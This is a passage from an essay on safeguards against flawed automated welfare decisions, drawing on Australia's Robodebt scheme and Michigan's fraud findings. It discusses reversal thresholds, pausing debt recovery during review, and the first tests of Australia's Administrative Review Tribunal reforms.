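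An organisation can also commit in advance to re-examine a method after a certain number of reversals. Suppose a benefits agency traces 30 reversals in three months to the same wage database, when 10 would be unusual. It could then check a random sample of 400 unappealed refusals that relied on that database to estimate how common the errors are. If 80 are wrong, it should recheck every such refusal.

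The threshold should depend on why the appeals succeeded. Thirty successful appeals over wrong wage records might reflect 30 separate errors, but a ruling that averaging is unlawful applies to every averaged debt, so one such ruling is enough to require an answer. At the average rate of the 431 Robodebt rulings, waiting for ten would have taken about two months. Carney puts the scheme's pace at 20,000 new debts a week. The scheme cannot have kept that up throughout, but at that pace it would have raised about 170,000 more debts in two months.

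In Michigan, only 8 percent of fraud findings were upheld, so a threshold based on that share would have worked. A threshold based on the number of reversals might have failed because so few people could appeal.

An organisation could stay below any threshold by settling strong cases before a ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four Australian agencies through documents and 14 interviews, mainly with operational staff, and found that the agencies learned especially little from cases that settled. It sensibly recommends that agencies report settlements and withdrawals to senior managers every quarter, along with the share of decisions the tribunal overturns. These reports would stay inside the agency, though, and Robodebt's managers already had the information.

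### Suspending the decision

The remaining safeguard is to stop enforcing a decision while someone is reviewing it. The Royal Commission recommends that the agency hold off recovering a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it to continue. The agency has to build the pause into the software that sends letters and places calls, because a note on the person's file will not stop either.

Suspending debt collection during an appeal can encourage weak appeals, as continuing Eldridge's benefits might have. This risk matters less for an old debt than for a continuing benefit, because the government pays out nothing more during the review and can collect the debt later if it wins. If collection continues during the review, someone living on benefits may lose a tax refund they need for rent.

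A pause limited to the person appealing would have helped few people in either case. In Australia, only about one in 2,000 debts reached the tribunal, and in Michigan many people did not learn of the accusation in time. The people affected needed the agency to stop using the method until someone settled whether it was sound. If the Australian department had done that in March 2017, it would have delayed collecting some genuine debts but avoided more than two years of unlawful ones.

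### The first test of Australia's new rules

Australia has since written several of these mechanisms into law. A new body, the Administrative Review Tribunal, replaced the old one on 14 October 2024. Kyrou lists what changed:

- The tribunal must publish rulings that involve a significant conclusion of law or have major implications for policy.
- Its leaders must look for systemic problems in its cases and report them to ministers and agencies.
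- It can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- A panel of senior members can give guidance rulings, which other members, apart from judges, must take into account in similar cases.
- A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic problems.

Kyrou believes that together these reforms would have stopped Robodebt by about March 2017, though he heads the tribunal and so has some stake in them. He also acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper*, which opened an inquiry in 2025, asks whether the limits on taking welfare cases to the panel are appropriate.

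The Australian Government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. But Carney notes that it refused to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so the workings of a future scheme could stay hidden in them. From 10 December 2026, organisations must say in their privacy policies if they use software for significant decisions about people, but they do not have to explain how it works.

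The first test came in August 2024, shortly before the old tribunal closed, when a senior panel ruled that Social Services had been assigning people's earnings to the wrong fortnights when it calculated debts. The dispute was about the calculation method, not any particular software. The department paused recovery of the affected debts, a better response than Robodebt's critics had received. In October it announced that it would review them using its own interpretation of the law instead of the panel's. Kyrou reported the matter in December as the tribunal's first systemic issue, and in March 2025 the Council decided not to hold an inquiry.

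The new system also failed to detect that software had been unlawfully cancelling some jobseekers' payments since April 2022. According to Carney, neither a tribunal ruling nor a referral revealed the problem. The responsible department noticed it very late and paused the cancellations itself.
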